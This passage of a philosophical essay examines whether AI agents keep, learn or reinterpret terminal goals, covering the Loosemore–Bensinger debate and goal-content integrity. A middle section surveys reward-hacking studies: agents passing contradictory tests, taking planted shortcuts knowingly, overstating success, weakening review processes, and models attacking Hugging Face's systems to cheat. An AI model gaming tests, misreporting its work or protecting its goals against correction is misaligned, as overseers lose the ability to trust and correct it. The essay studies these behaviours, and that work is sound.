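The interpretation matters if the machine can affect whether it has a purpose. Suppose the envelope is empty, but the manager will write a note if the machine keeps asking for one. If fulfilling a purpose scores 10 and having none scores 0, the machine should keep asking. The desire for ice cream doesn't seem to work like this, since few people would take a pill to make themselves crave ice cream tomorrow just so they could satisfy the craving. This is a reason to doubt a claim by a commenter on the post that anyone with a conditional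 desire would rather satisfy it than have it cancelled. A designer who didn't want the machine to seek a purpose could make its goal refer to what was in the envelope when the manager sealed it, which the machine can't change now.

An agent that has no purpose also differs from one that has a purpose but would do too much harm by fulfilling it. McDaniel and Bradley suggest that an ordinary desire, such as for Bob to be happy, is conditional on its fulfilment not having terrible consequences. According to the post, however, a billion deaths would outweigh this desire without cancelling it, because one would still lament Bob's unhappiness. Bradley agreed in the comments that outweighing was the better description of that case. Similarly, if shredding the invoices would start a fire, a machine that also cared about the staff should leave the invoices alone, but it would still have an unfulfilled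 purpose.

### Changing the note

Referring to the envelope at a fixed time also prevents the machine from making its goal easier. If its goal were to realise whatever values the envelope contained at the end of the week, it could replace the manager's note with a request that every whole number have a larger one. That is already true, so the machine would achieve its goal with no further work, whatever happened to the manager's invoices.

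Petersen calls this kind of mistake "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because it adjusts one's desires to fit one's beliefs. For example, someone who can't reach some grapes might decide that they didn't want them anyway. He warns that an agent that adjusts its own utility function will be under pressure to do this, because its plans look better if the function comes to favour outcomes that are easy to reach.

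The formula doesn't have to reward this. *Superintelligence 21* imagines an AI whose owner calls some of its actions "friendly". An agent that wants to hear the word has a reason to trick its owner into saying it, but an agent that treats the word as a clue to something else it cares about does not. Similarly, an agent that wants the occupant to be comfortable has no reason to screw down the metal in the thermostat, and an agent that wants to know what the manager sealed in the envelope wouldn't gain by forging her note, since a forgery is poor evidence of the contents. However, a critic in the reading group pointed out that it is hard to ensure a machine learns to treat the word as a clue when both interpretations fit its training.

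### Whether an agent can learn a terminal goal

Petersen adapts to machines an old argument, which he traces to Aristotle and Hume, that reasoning can't alter an agent's final ends. Learning means adjusting something in response to error, and error requires a standard. If an agent adjusts a goal to meet some further standard, then the goal was only a means, and the standard was the real terminal goal. For example, the chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen only because queens help it win, and it will sacrifice the queen if that wins the game.

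Bostrom accepts the conclusion for the AI with the envelope. On his view, its final goal never changes, and the AI only learns what the goal involves. Petersen thinks this counts as learning one's values, and gives the example of Scrooge in *A Christmas Carol*. We could say that Scrooge stopped wanting to hoard wealth and began wanting to spread good cheer, or that he always wanted to be happy and was wrong about what happiness was. Petersen accepts either description, because on both Scrooge has made a vague goal more specific.

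The comparison with the queen is misleading in one respect. A queen is a means of winning, but if the note asks the machine to shred the invoices, shredding them is what fulfilling the note consists in, just as keeping quiet in front of the drunk was an instance of being civil. The machine's wish to shred them depends on its belief about what the note says, and would disappear if the machine found it had misread the handwriting, but that doesn't make the wish instrumental.

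Scrooge has no envelope, so something else has to show him that he was wrong about happiness. His beliefs about happiness affect what he wants, which affects what he does and therefore what he learns. Petersen argues that the agent ultimately settles such cases by seeking overall coherence. He compares this to seating wedding guests by trying different arrangements, treating no one's seat as fixed, to put people near those they like and away from those they don't. Unlike the instruction to want whatever one wants, this process can rule things out. But it doesn't guarantee a single answer, because two people could start with different desires and reach equally coherent ideas of happiness. Petersen also acknowledges that nobody can seek coherence without already having desires or other directives.

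### The charge of fetishism

Moral philosophers have debated a goal of this form, the desire to do whatever is right. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that a person moved mainly by this desire has a moral fetish. Smith aimed this argument at externalists, who hold that judging an act to be right moves people only if they also have some separate desire. Bosco (2025) reconstructs the argument in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*

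Smith observes that when good people change their minds about what is right, their motives reliably change too. In Bosco's example, someone feels no inclination to give to a bee charity until a volunteer explains why bees matter. The person then judges that they should give, and wants to. Smith thinks externalists can explain this only by saying that good people have a basic desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, and want to help the bees because helping is right. But he thinks good people care directly about things like honesty, justice and the welfare of their friends. He borrows an example from Bernard Williams, in which a man has "one thought too many" if he saves his wife because it is the right thing to do.

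Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in 1999 that there is nothing implausible about a good person wanting to be moral. According to Wallace's (2001) commentary on her article, she agrees that it would be implausible if this were a good person's only basic desire, but externalists don't have to claim that it is. Someone can want to do what is right and also care about honesty for its own sake, and a concern that began with the desire to be moral can later become independent of it.

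Bosco adds that people don't find the same kind of motive objectionable in matters of health or prudence. If someone who wants to do whatever is healthy gives up smoking on learning that it is unhealthy, nobody accuses them of making a fetish of health. She also argues that a desire to do what is right can be the only thing that gets a person to act well. Jonas Olson had suggested such a case, in which someone doesn't much care about the feelings of a self-absorbed friend but invites him to a party because it would be wrong to make him so sad.

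These replies make it doubtful that the desire is always a defect. But even if Smith is right, his charge is against the character of people who have the desire, not the desire's coherence. He describes an agent who wants to do whatever is right, forms a view about what that is, and acts on it. If that view changes, the agent's motives change too, but the basic desire stays the same. The desire therefore seems to rank the agent's options and to keep its content as the agent learns. Smith also thinks reformed people don't work this way, since their motives seem to follow directly from their new values. But this desire could be a coherent goal even if nobody had it.

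Wallace raises a different worry about fetishism, which applies more directly to the envelope. He complains that Svavarsdóttir's account leaves open whether the things that move moral people deserve their concern. It is compatible with morality being a collective fetish, meaning an irrational interest in things that don't merit it. Svavarsdóttir (2001) accepted that the account leaves this open but denied that this was an objection, because an account of the psychology behind moral motives shouldn't be expected to show that those motives have merit.

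Nothing stops the machine from adopting an unworthy purpose. If the note asks it to arrange the office pens by brand and guard them forever, it will do that as diligently as it would pursue any other purpose. This is a good reason not to admire the machine, and perhaps not to build it, but the goal is still coherent because it is clear what the machine is trying to do with the pens.

### Searching for an objective purpose

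Some people think that any sufficiently intelligent agent would go looking for a purpose that nobody gave it. In online discussions of Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, an argument along these lines comes up:

1. Nobody has shown that there is no objective purpose, and it would be a fallacy to infer that there is none from the fact that nobody has found one.
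2. An intelligent agent would avoid the fallacy and take seriously the possibility that there is an objective purpose.
3. So it would try to discover that purpose and fulfil it, whatever goal it started with.

The case of the envelope may seem to support this argument. One might say that if there is no objective purpose, nothing the agent does matters, so the agent should disregard that possibility and act as if there is such a purpose.

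It is a mistake to infer that an agent that takes the possibility of an objective purpose seriously will try to fulfil that purpose. Suppose a machine wants as many paperclips as possible. It can make 1,000 clips this week, or 900 if it spends some of the time searching for an objective purpose. Unless the search helps it make clips later, it will prefer to make 1,000, whatever the probability that such a purpose exists. If it did find the purpose, it would have no interest in acting on it. In Yudkowsky's example, learning about penicillin changes what the agent does only because the agent already cares whether the sister lives.

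An agent with no terminal goal wouldn't search either. The possibility of an empty envelope didn't affect the office machine's choice because the machine gave positive scores to fulfilling a purpose and 0 to everything that might happen without one. An agent with no terminal goal would give 0 to fulfilling a purpose as well.

Connecting purposes to rationality could repair the argument. Wallace assumes that moral considerations are real reasons for any agent, and that rational agents are moved by what they judge they have reason to do. He concludes that an agent who deliberates correctly and is otherwise rational will be motivated to act morally. If an objective purpose also gave every agent reasons, a fully rational agent would be motivated to fulfil it.

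This needs much more than the possibility that such a purpose exists. Wallace himself thinks that someone can accept a moral judgement without accepting that it gives them a reason to act, and that this need not be a conceptual mistake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and an agent could have a great deal of that skill but lack whatever else full rationality requires. Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical designs and as physically possible machines. If so, a very capable agent could ignore an objective purpose even if one existed. Bostrom's claim therefore doesn't depend on there being no objective values, though the argument's supporters tend to suppose it does.

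### Goals that name something to discover

On a more modest argument, an agent can have almost any goal, but many of the goals people would give an AI name properties whose details are still unknown. An AI would have far more to learn about what counts as success if its goal were "long-term productivity for humanity" than if it were "as many paperclips as possible". An AI with the productivity goal might at first favour forced labour, then investigate what productivity for humanity involves and conclude that it requires respecting people's autonomy. Agents with such goals might therefore converge on similar values as they learned more, without changing their terminal goals.

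Investigation brings agents' beliefs together, but it brings their conduct together only if they already share a goal. Suppose two machines both aim to follow the instructions in their manager's note. Before reading it, one is 90% sure that the instruction is to shred the invoices, and the other is 90% sure that it is to keep them. Once both have read the note, they will agree about what to do. But a third machine, whose goal is to make paperclips, can read the same note and carry on making paperclips.

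The forced labour example also depends on what "productivity for humanity" means. If it means output per person, the AI might discover that forced labour lowers output in the long run and avoid it for that reason. But if forced labour turned out to raise output, nothing the AI learned about output would give it a reason to avoid forced labour. If the phrase includes how well people's lives go, facts about autonomy could rule forced labour out. The AI can't decide between these meanings just by studying economies more closely.

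An agent may be able to work out a purpose it doesn't yet know by studying the people who gave it the goal, provided that the goal is about what they meant. Likewise, measuring the air again wouldn't settle the disagreement between the two machines with different rules for "stuffy", but asking the manager might.

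## Does understanding the purpose of an instruction make it the agent's goal?

The office machine can usually find out what the manager meant by asking her, but it may still not do it. Suppose she wants the staff to get the supplies they ask for, so she gives the machine the goal of having no open supply requests at five o'clock. At half past four, the machine notices that it could delete the requests. It also realises that this would defeat the point of the goal.

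The AI researcher Richard Loosemore thinks a machine would be incoherent if it understood the purpose of an instruction but acted against that purpose anyway. Rob Bensinger, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks such a machine could be coherent, because it can know what someone meant without being motivated to act on it.

### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, attacks stories in which a superintelligent machine pursues a well-meant goal to a horrible end. In one of them, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published, a machine has the goal of maximising human happiness. It finds that the easiest way is to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore finds it inconsistent to suppose that a machine could be clever enough to be unstoppable and still think that benevolence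 might involve doing this to people against their will. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. If its designers protest that a plan conflicts with what they intended, that is strong evidence that its reasoning has gone wrong.
3. A machine that carries on regardless is treating its conclusion as beyond error.
4. So the machine knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible, which is incoherent.

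He supports the first premise with facts any such machine would know about itself. Its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion can depend on where it stopped. He calls the attitude in the third premise the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", and expects a machine that started with this doctrine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

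Loosemore thinks the doctrine seems natural only to people who assume a certain way of storing goals. In what he calls a Canonical Logical AI, a goal is an explicit statement, in the same form as the machine's statements of fact, and a utility function scores states of the world. His alternative is "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements keep adjusting to satisfy weak constraints between them. The machine's motivation is then spread across all the constraints, so no single badly worded statement can ruin it. He counts the roughly seven billion people alive as working examples of swarm relaxation, and says there are no working examples of a Canonical Logical AI.

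### Bensinger's argument from timing

Bensinger had already answered an earlier version of this argument. He imagines summoning a superintelligence, wishing for his values to be fulfilled, and ending up in a heap of ashes. The machine wasn't too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and it didn't hate him. It just didn't care what he meant. His reasoning comes to this:

1. What a machine does depends on its criteria for choosing as well as on its beliefs.
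2. Greater intelligence improves its beliefs, but changes its criteria only if the criteria already call for that.
3. Programmers have to write the first criteria before the machine is clever enough to interpret them, and before they can say in detail what they themselves value.
4. So the machine may come to understand exactly what they meant while its criteria still favour something else.

One possible remedy is to tell the machine to adopt its programmers' real values as soon as it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger replies that somebody has to write this instruction in code too, for a machine that doesn't yet understand it. The programmers would have to give the machine signs for recognising their real values, and if the signs were slightly wrong, it would adopt the wrong values.

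He allows that an intent can be a goal, and says that programmers who found out how to make a machine care about their true intentions would have solved the problem. The machine with the sealed envelope would not be a counterexample to his view, because its designer gave it the goal of following the note. He denies only that a machine gets such a goal automatically by becoming good at understanding people.

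### Fallible about what?

Loosemore's second premise is the weak one. A reply in the online discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that a machine could accept that any of its factual beliefs might be wrong and still not regard its goal as something that could be mistaken. The reply suggests that Loosemore's real target is "goal infallibility".

The supply requests show the difference. Let p be the probability, in the machine's view, that the manager wanted only an empty list. Deleting the requests is certain to empty it. Delivering everything by five has a 0.9 chance of success, and success would satisfy her whichever she meant. The expected utilities under two possible goals are:

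| Stored goal | Delete the requests | Deliver the supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The list is empty at five | 1 | 0.9 |
| Whatever she meant by "no open requests" happens | p | 0.9 |

Suppose p starts at 0.95. Both machines plan to delete the requests. When the manager sees the plan and protests, p falls to 0.02 in both. The machine with the second goal now delivers the supplies, but the machine with the first goal still deletes the requests, because p doesn't appear in its row. Its estimate of what she meant has changed as much as the other machine's. It would also change its plan if she showed it that the software restores deleted requests within minutes. So it is neither treating itself as infallible nor contradicting itself.

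A machine can reason correctly from a goal that its designers got wrong. This is an objection to Loosemore, whose imaginary engineers tell the machine that a design error is a perfect example of faulty reasoning.

His argument is stronger when the stored goal is vague. If a machine's goal is human happiness, and it knows that its concept of happiness is vague, it should treat a protest from the people it is about to put in jars as evidence about what happiness is. Bensinger's conclusion requires a goal that doesn't depend on what people mean by a word. The online reply gives the example of a machine whose goal is for people's brain chemistry to resemble, as closely as possible, a state extracted from its training data. What people say about happiness is irrelevant to whether their brain chemistry matches that state.

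Loosemore recounts an older exchange about the same point. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal depended on a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and which eventually filled the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiles. The researcher Bill Hibbard objected that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a tiny picture from a human face. It could, but its goal depends on what the network classifies as a smile. If another part of the AI learns more about faces while the network stays the same, the AI will still make the pictures even though it knows they aren't people.

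Some critics of Bensinger reply that nobody has a reason to separate a machine's goals from its knowledge, which it keeps updating, and that connecting them is the natural design. That may well be true, but then the machine acts on its designers' intent because they connected its goals to its knowledge. A machine without that connection would be badly designed rather than incoherent.

### Asking first

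Loosemore also proposes adding "checking code", which compares what the machine is about to do with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called something like this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that must check with people before acting would rewire their brains before asking them. In a longer version of the paper, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he adds that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes efficiency overrides everything else, when a designer could easily give it a much lower priority.

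Yudkowsky's check is a quantity to maximise, whereas Loosemore's is a condition the machine must meet before it acts. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates what can go wrong with the first kind through the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until it gets an outcome that scores well. Any future in which the user presses the device's Regret Button gets a hugely negative score. A burning beam then falls on the user before they can reach the button, so the button is never pressed and the outcome fully satisfies the scoring rule.

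A condition on acting would rule out the beam, as long as it covered everything the device might do. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives such conditions a central place, arguing that the motives that matter most for following instructions safely are motives to reject options for rogue behaviour, rather than long-term goals about the world. Loosemore is therefore right that a machine could have such a check, and that the check could outrank its other goals. But intelligence alone doesn't provide this check either. The designer has to include it and decide what counts as asking. For example, if the office machine asked the manager, "May I tidy up the list?", she would probably say yes.

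### Telling a model what the task is for

Language models offer a way to test parts of this dispute. They are neural networks trained mostly on text, and nobody writes a goal statement into them in the way Bensinger imagines. This makes them closer to Loosemore's second design, though he had in mind a whole architecture that nobody had built. They are also good at working out what people mean. Some writers argue that today's models already count as evidence against Bensinger, because they not only understand what people mean but usually do it.

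The exceptions mostly go under the name of reward hacking, which is scoring highly on a task by a strategy that its designer didn't intend. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, surveys the evidence for MIRI. (MIRI is one of the targets of Loosemore's paper, so it has a stake in the matter, but most of the results come from other groups.) The survey reproduces a table from a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gave a model the same task with several different additions to the prompt and recorded how often it reward hacked:

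| Addition to the prompt | Reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help research on Alzheimer's disease, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The request about the designer's intent matters most here, and it had the highest rate of the five. The table doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences between rows may be noise, but the rate was at least 70% under every wording.

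### Tests that contradict the task

It is often hard to tell whether a model has cheated or found an unusual solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoid this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took programming tasks that come with automatic tests and altered the tests to conflict with the written description. For example, the description might ask for a function that identifies prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. They told the models to prioritize the description over the tests, so any model that passes has departed from its instructions.

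One study tested eight models on 349 software repair tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench and 103 programming problems from another called LiveCodeBench. Each task had two versions, one with the expected answer changed in a single test and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repair tasks with a changed answer and 54% of those with a contradictory test, but only 2.9% of the programming problems with a changed answer.

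Prompt wording made a large difference on the programming problems with contradictory tests. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of them under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict one, which told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, a stricter prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human did more, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

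These results have two possible explanations. A model may know that the user wants it to follow the description and pass the test anyway, as Bensinger's machine would, or it may misjudge what the user wants. A human programmer who found that a test contradicted a description might reasonably guess that the description was out of date. The effect of the prompts suggests that misjudgement explains much of the cheating on the programming problems, since the strict prompt made the user's wishes clearer. Misjudgement is a less convincing explanation for the repair tasks, where more than half of GPT-5's attempts still passed under strict instructions.

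### Shortcuts that the agent has noticed

Separating the two explanations requires evidence of what the model recognised at the time. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to providing it. The researchers asked seven AI agents to build statistical models that predict a value for each row of a table, and planted a shortcut in the data. In one task, rows from the same source appear in both the training data and the public test. It is as if the agent had to predict households' electricity bills and could look up each household's earlier bills instead of learning what makes bills high. The shortcut works on the public test but fails on the researchers' hidden test, which in this analogy contains new households.

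Prasad and colleagues gave agents three kinds of task. Two contained something real to learn, but the third used coin flips as labels, so an honest agent could do no better than 50%. They ran each task with three data set sizes and two prompts, repeating each combination ten times, for a total of 180 runs per agent. Two language models judged the final solutions and classed 57.1% of the runs as reward hacks. The rate was 82.5% on the task with shared sources and 16.3% on the coin-flip task. A third judge, from a model family not used for the agents, classed 59.5% as reward hacks.

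The first prompt asked only for the best score, so an agent could reasonably have thought that the score was what the user wanted. The second prompt warned against these kinds of shortcuts, but the average rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. The change varied widely between agents. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate, which was 55.6% without the request and 56.3% with it in a smaller set of runs.

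Prasad and colleagues then had another judge look for signs of awareness in the runs that both original judges had classed as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents showed awareness in at least 88% of those runs. That figure includes runs in which the agent named the shortcut and was pleased with it, so an agent counted as aware isn't necessarily like Bensinger's genie. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. An agent that reports a trick as a success may not have seen that it defeats the purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a better example of the genie, because it explicitly questioned the shortcut's validity in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs and submitted the solution anyway. In those runs, at least, recognising the problem wasn't enough to change what the agent did.

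Knowing how to exploit an evaluator also does not always lead a model to do it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) separately scores whether a model judges its own solution to be correct, predicts what the evaluator will accept, and works out how to exploit a gap between the two. In one comparison, the instruction-trained version of Meta's Llama 3 had the strongest signal (0.82) under direct probing for this kind of knowledge, but it hacked less often than the other instruction-trained models, at a rate of 0.48. The paper suggests that safety training partly suppressed the hacking without removing the knowledge behind it.

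### From 11 hours to 270

How far a score can drift from its point is clearest in an evaluation that METR (2026) published in June of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a task takes a skilled person if the model succeeds at such tasks half of the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the evaluation or uses strategies that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. The estimate of the time horizon depends heavily on what one does with those runs:

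| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The model's behavior is the same in every row, but its horizon is more than 23 times as long when success means getting the result the scoring program rewards as when it means doing the task within the rules. METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks are reliable, and discarding the runs in which the model cheated leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats, so some of the gap may reflect confusion about the rules.

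Confusion is a poor explanation of the most extreme case in Rogero's survey. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. It is hard to interpret a test in a way that implies its author wanted this. Transluce, a research group, also found such behaviour outside tests. In records of real coding sessions, agents overstated their success and weakened the processes meant to review them, and Transluce rated nearly 2% of the sessions as severe.

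If Loosemore were right that intelligence itself leads a machine to correct a goal that misfires, one might expect more capable models to cheat less, but the findings conflict. Zhong and colleagues found that stronger models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. According to Rogero, another benchmark, SpecBench, showed less reward hacking among more capable models. Loosemore had a superintelligence in mind, so he could say that these models aren't yet clever enough to notice the contradiction. But they can already question a shortcut and still use it, and his argument gives no reason to think that more intelligence would change that.

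### Whether the models want a high score

A terminal goal of getting a high score would explain these models' cheating, but it fits poorly with the rest of their behaviour. An agent that ranked outcomes only by its score should take a shortcut whenever it identifies one that works. In BAITBENCH, the same agent sometimes took the shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure, and Prasad and colleagues describe the behaviour as a random tendency that developers might be able to shift. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% is also hard to reconcile with a fixed goal of passing tests, unless the strict prompt changed what the model predicted would earn a good score. A terminal goal of doing what the user meant fits no better, because an agent with that goal wouldn't submit work whose validity it had just questioned.

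Training can explain cheating without attributing either goal to the model. Developers reinforce whatever behaviour scores well, so a model that cheats successfully during training becomes more likely to cheat later. It could learn this habit without representing a high score as something to achieve, much as people keep reaching for where a light switch used to be.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested a model's goals more directly, in an experiment Rogero also describes, by changing the model's beliefs and observing its behaviour. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers prefer and what the grading program rewards. When these conflicted, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as its training progressed. The same method could distinguish the two machines with the list of requests, by changing p and seeing whether their plans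 change. The result suggests that o3's choices depend on what it thinks the grader rewards. But a model could try to satisfy the grader as an end in itself, as a means to something else, or from a habit of satisfying whatever does the marking, and all three would produce the same result.

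## Can a goal stay fixed while the agent's understanding of it changes?

Changing an agent's beliefs and watching what it does can reveal its goal only if the goal stays the same while the beliefs change. Many writers on AI expect any rational agent to keep its goal, because an agent that wants something has a reason to go on wanting it. But an agent represents its goal using its current ideas about the world, and it may have to give up some of those ideas as it learns.

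### Why an agent would keep its goal

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008, as *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reports, that AI agents will try to preserve their utility functions and stop other agents from corrupting them. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity. His reasoning is short:

1. An agent chooses actions by how well they serve its present final goals.
2. The agent is more likely to achieve those goals if it still has them later.
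3. So it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them.

The argument applies only to final goals. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal is even more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to last, as long as some copy still has the goal.

The argument depends on the agent judging the future by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) defines three types of agent that differ on this point. Suppose the paperclip machine can rewrite its utility function to give every outcome a score of 1,000,000. It will make 1,000 clips if it leaves the function alone and none if it rewrites it. The three types would score the two options like this:

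| Type of agent | Leave the function alone | Rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic: uses its present function and expects the rewrite to change what it does | 1,000 | 0 |
| Ignorant: uses its present function but overlooks the effect on what it does | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hedonistic: uses whatever function it will have by then | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to protect its goal. The ignorant agent might rewrite it for no reason at all, and the hedonistic agent would do so eagerly. (The machine with the sealed envelope also used weights that it would have only later, but those weights were estimates of something fixed, namely what the note asked for.)

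Even a realistic agent will sometimes change its goal. Suppose a supplier offers the machine 2,000 clips on condition that it comes to value keeping its contracts as an end in itself, and can check that it has done so. The machine's present utility function counts clips, so it should accept. Bostrom also describes an agent that might delete part of its utility function because that part takes up a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision, and one whose final goal is to become an agent motivated by compassion. So the argument shows that a rational agent won't change its goal unless the change serves the goal it already has. It assumes that the agent can tell what would serve that goal, but new knowledge can undermine that assumption.

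### What learning can do to a goal

Return to the paperclip machine that starts out with "paperclip" as a basic item and later describes the whole office as arrangements of atoms. Its stored goal may contain the word "paperclip" throughout, but any of these things could happen:

- **A richer description.** The machine learns what steel is made of. Everything that counted as a clip still counts, and it is clear how to classify whatever the machine comes across next.
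- **A choice between readings.** The machine finds out how to make a clip 20 nanometres long. Its old goal never settled whether such an object would count, so something has to settle it now.
- **A new goal.** The machine stops wanting ordinary steel clips, though it was never wrong about what they were, and starts wanting staples.

We can tell a new goal from a new understanding of the same goal by comparing the machine's verdicts before and after it learns. Only a new goal reverses an old verdict, and correcting a factual mistake doesn't count as a reversal. For example, if one of the "clips" in the cupboard turns out to be a photograph of a clip, the machine can stop counting it and still have the same goal.

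### Paperclips that can't clip anything

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, lists questions that the goal of maximising paperclips leaves open. Do staples count? Do clips count if they would snap on first use, or if they exist only in a computer simulation? His most important question is whether objects exactly like the clips on our desks would count if they could never hold paper, because the machine had turned all the paper and people into more of these objects.

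The best plan for making paperclips depends on whether any clip-shaped object counts as one. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁷ grams, so a machine that could turn all of it into 1-gram clip-shaped objects would make about 6 × 10²⁷ of them. A more modest plan might make a trillion clips and leave the paper and the people alone. If shape is enough, converting the Earth makes 6 × 10¹⁵ times as many clips as the modest plan. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, converting the Earth makes none, because no paper or people would be left.

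Showing the machine a sample and asking for more like it wouldn't help, because the machine would need to know which of the sample's features matter, since it has a history and some dust on it as well as a shape. Petersen concludes that nobody can program even a slightly abstract goal in full detail, so the machine has to fill in the details by reasoning. He draws on specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making vague ends more specific. As with Scrooge's idea of happiness, the standard for specifying the goal is overall coherence. For example, a machine that believes there is no such substance as phlebotinum can't coherently aim to make clips out of it.

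The example of the useless clips shows that "maximise paperclips" is a less definite goal than it looks. It could mean making things shaped like paperclips or making things that are useful as paperclips, and the second reading is fairly harmless. A machine wouldn't necessarily settle on that reading, though, because a machine with a goal defined only by shape is just as coherent as one with a goal defined by use.

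Petersen hopes that coherence can do more than this. He discusses a character, invented by Derek Parfit, who cares about his future pain in the usual way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would have to live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom had written that Parfit's character could be perfectly good at choosing means to his ends. Petersen replies that Hortense seems to change her final goals twice a week, which violates Bostrom's own principle of goal-content integrity.

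Petersen is right that this is a change of goal. Hortense ranks the same operation one way on Monday and the opposite way on Tuesday, without learning anything in between. But a machine that wants as many clip-shaped objects as possible every day has no such conflict between its present and future goals. Petersen mentions Gibbard's objection that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could seek to maximise suffering. Coherence over time doesn't by itself rule out such goals, but he thinks certain beliefs that any superintelligence would have can rule them out.

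### Whether technical terms can pin a goal down

Perhaps a designer could avoid these questions by defining a clip by its alloy, shape and size, without mentioning what it is for. Petersen allows that such a goal's meaning might stay fixed while the machine learns. Totschnig (2020) disagrees in *Fully Autonomous AI*, a paper arguing that a machine could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense of choosing its own goal.

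Totschnig points out that technical terms depend on other terms, and all of them depend on scientific theories. A metre is the distance that light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, so a goal that specifies a size in metres relies on our understanding of light, vacuums and time. If the theories turned out to be confused, an agent would have to reinterpret the goal or abandon it. He compares this to receiving an order today that mentions phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. If we read the order as its writers understood it, nobody can carry it out. If we read it as they would have understood it had they known modern chemistry, we have to work out what they would have wanted. Lawyers have a similar dispute about how to read old constitutions.

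A defender of fixed goals could say that the goal is nominally the same throughout. Totschnig replies that this gives us no control. Humans have had many different worldviews, and a superhuman AI's could be stranger than any of them, so we can't predict how it would understand our words. He concludes that, for practical purposes, an AI that reinterprets its goal as it learns is determining its own goal.

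Totschnig is right that precision doesn't make a goal immune to new knowledge. But theories often change without affecting the cases that matter to the goal. When the present definition of the metre replaced the previous one in 1983, everyday objects stayed the same length. Even an order to stop phlogiston escaping from the roof beams may survive the rejection of phlogiston theory, since whoever gave it plainly wanted the beams not to burn. An order to bottle a pint of phlogiston can't be carried out, because phlogiston doesn't exist. Totschnig's argument therefore establishes that new knowledge can force a choice between interpretations of a goal or reveal that the goal is impossible to achieve.

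Totschnig's argument doesn't establish that the agent can make the choice however it likes. If the agent's goal is to do what the goal's authors would have wanted, there may be a right answer that it has to discover. Our inability to predict that answer doesn't mean the agent invents its own goal. We can't predict what proof a mathematician will find, but we can still know which theorem she is trying to prove. Bostrom agrees with part of Totschnig's point. In a passage of *Superintelligence* that Totschnig quotes, he expects an AI to go through the equivalent of scientific revolutions and hopes that an essentially unchanging final value can guide it through them, though he says how to arrange this is an open question.

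### Whether a machine would want a reason for its goal

Totschnig has another argument, which he considers incontrovertible. It runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are.
2. A goal has force only because it furthers some higher value or principle.
3. So the AI would regard a goal with no such basis as irrelevant.
4. So it would adopt only goals that seem valid in light of the values it recognises.

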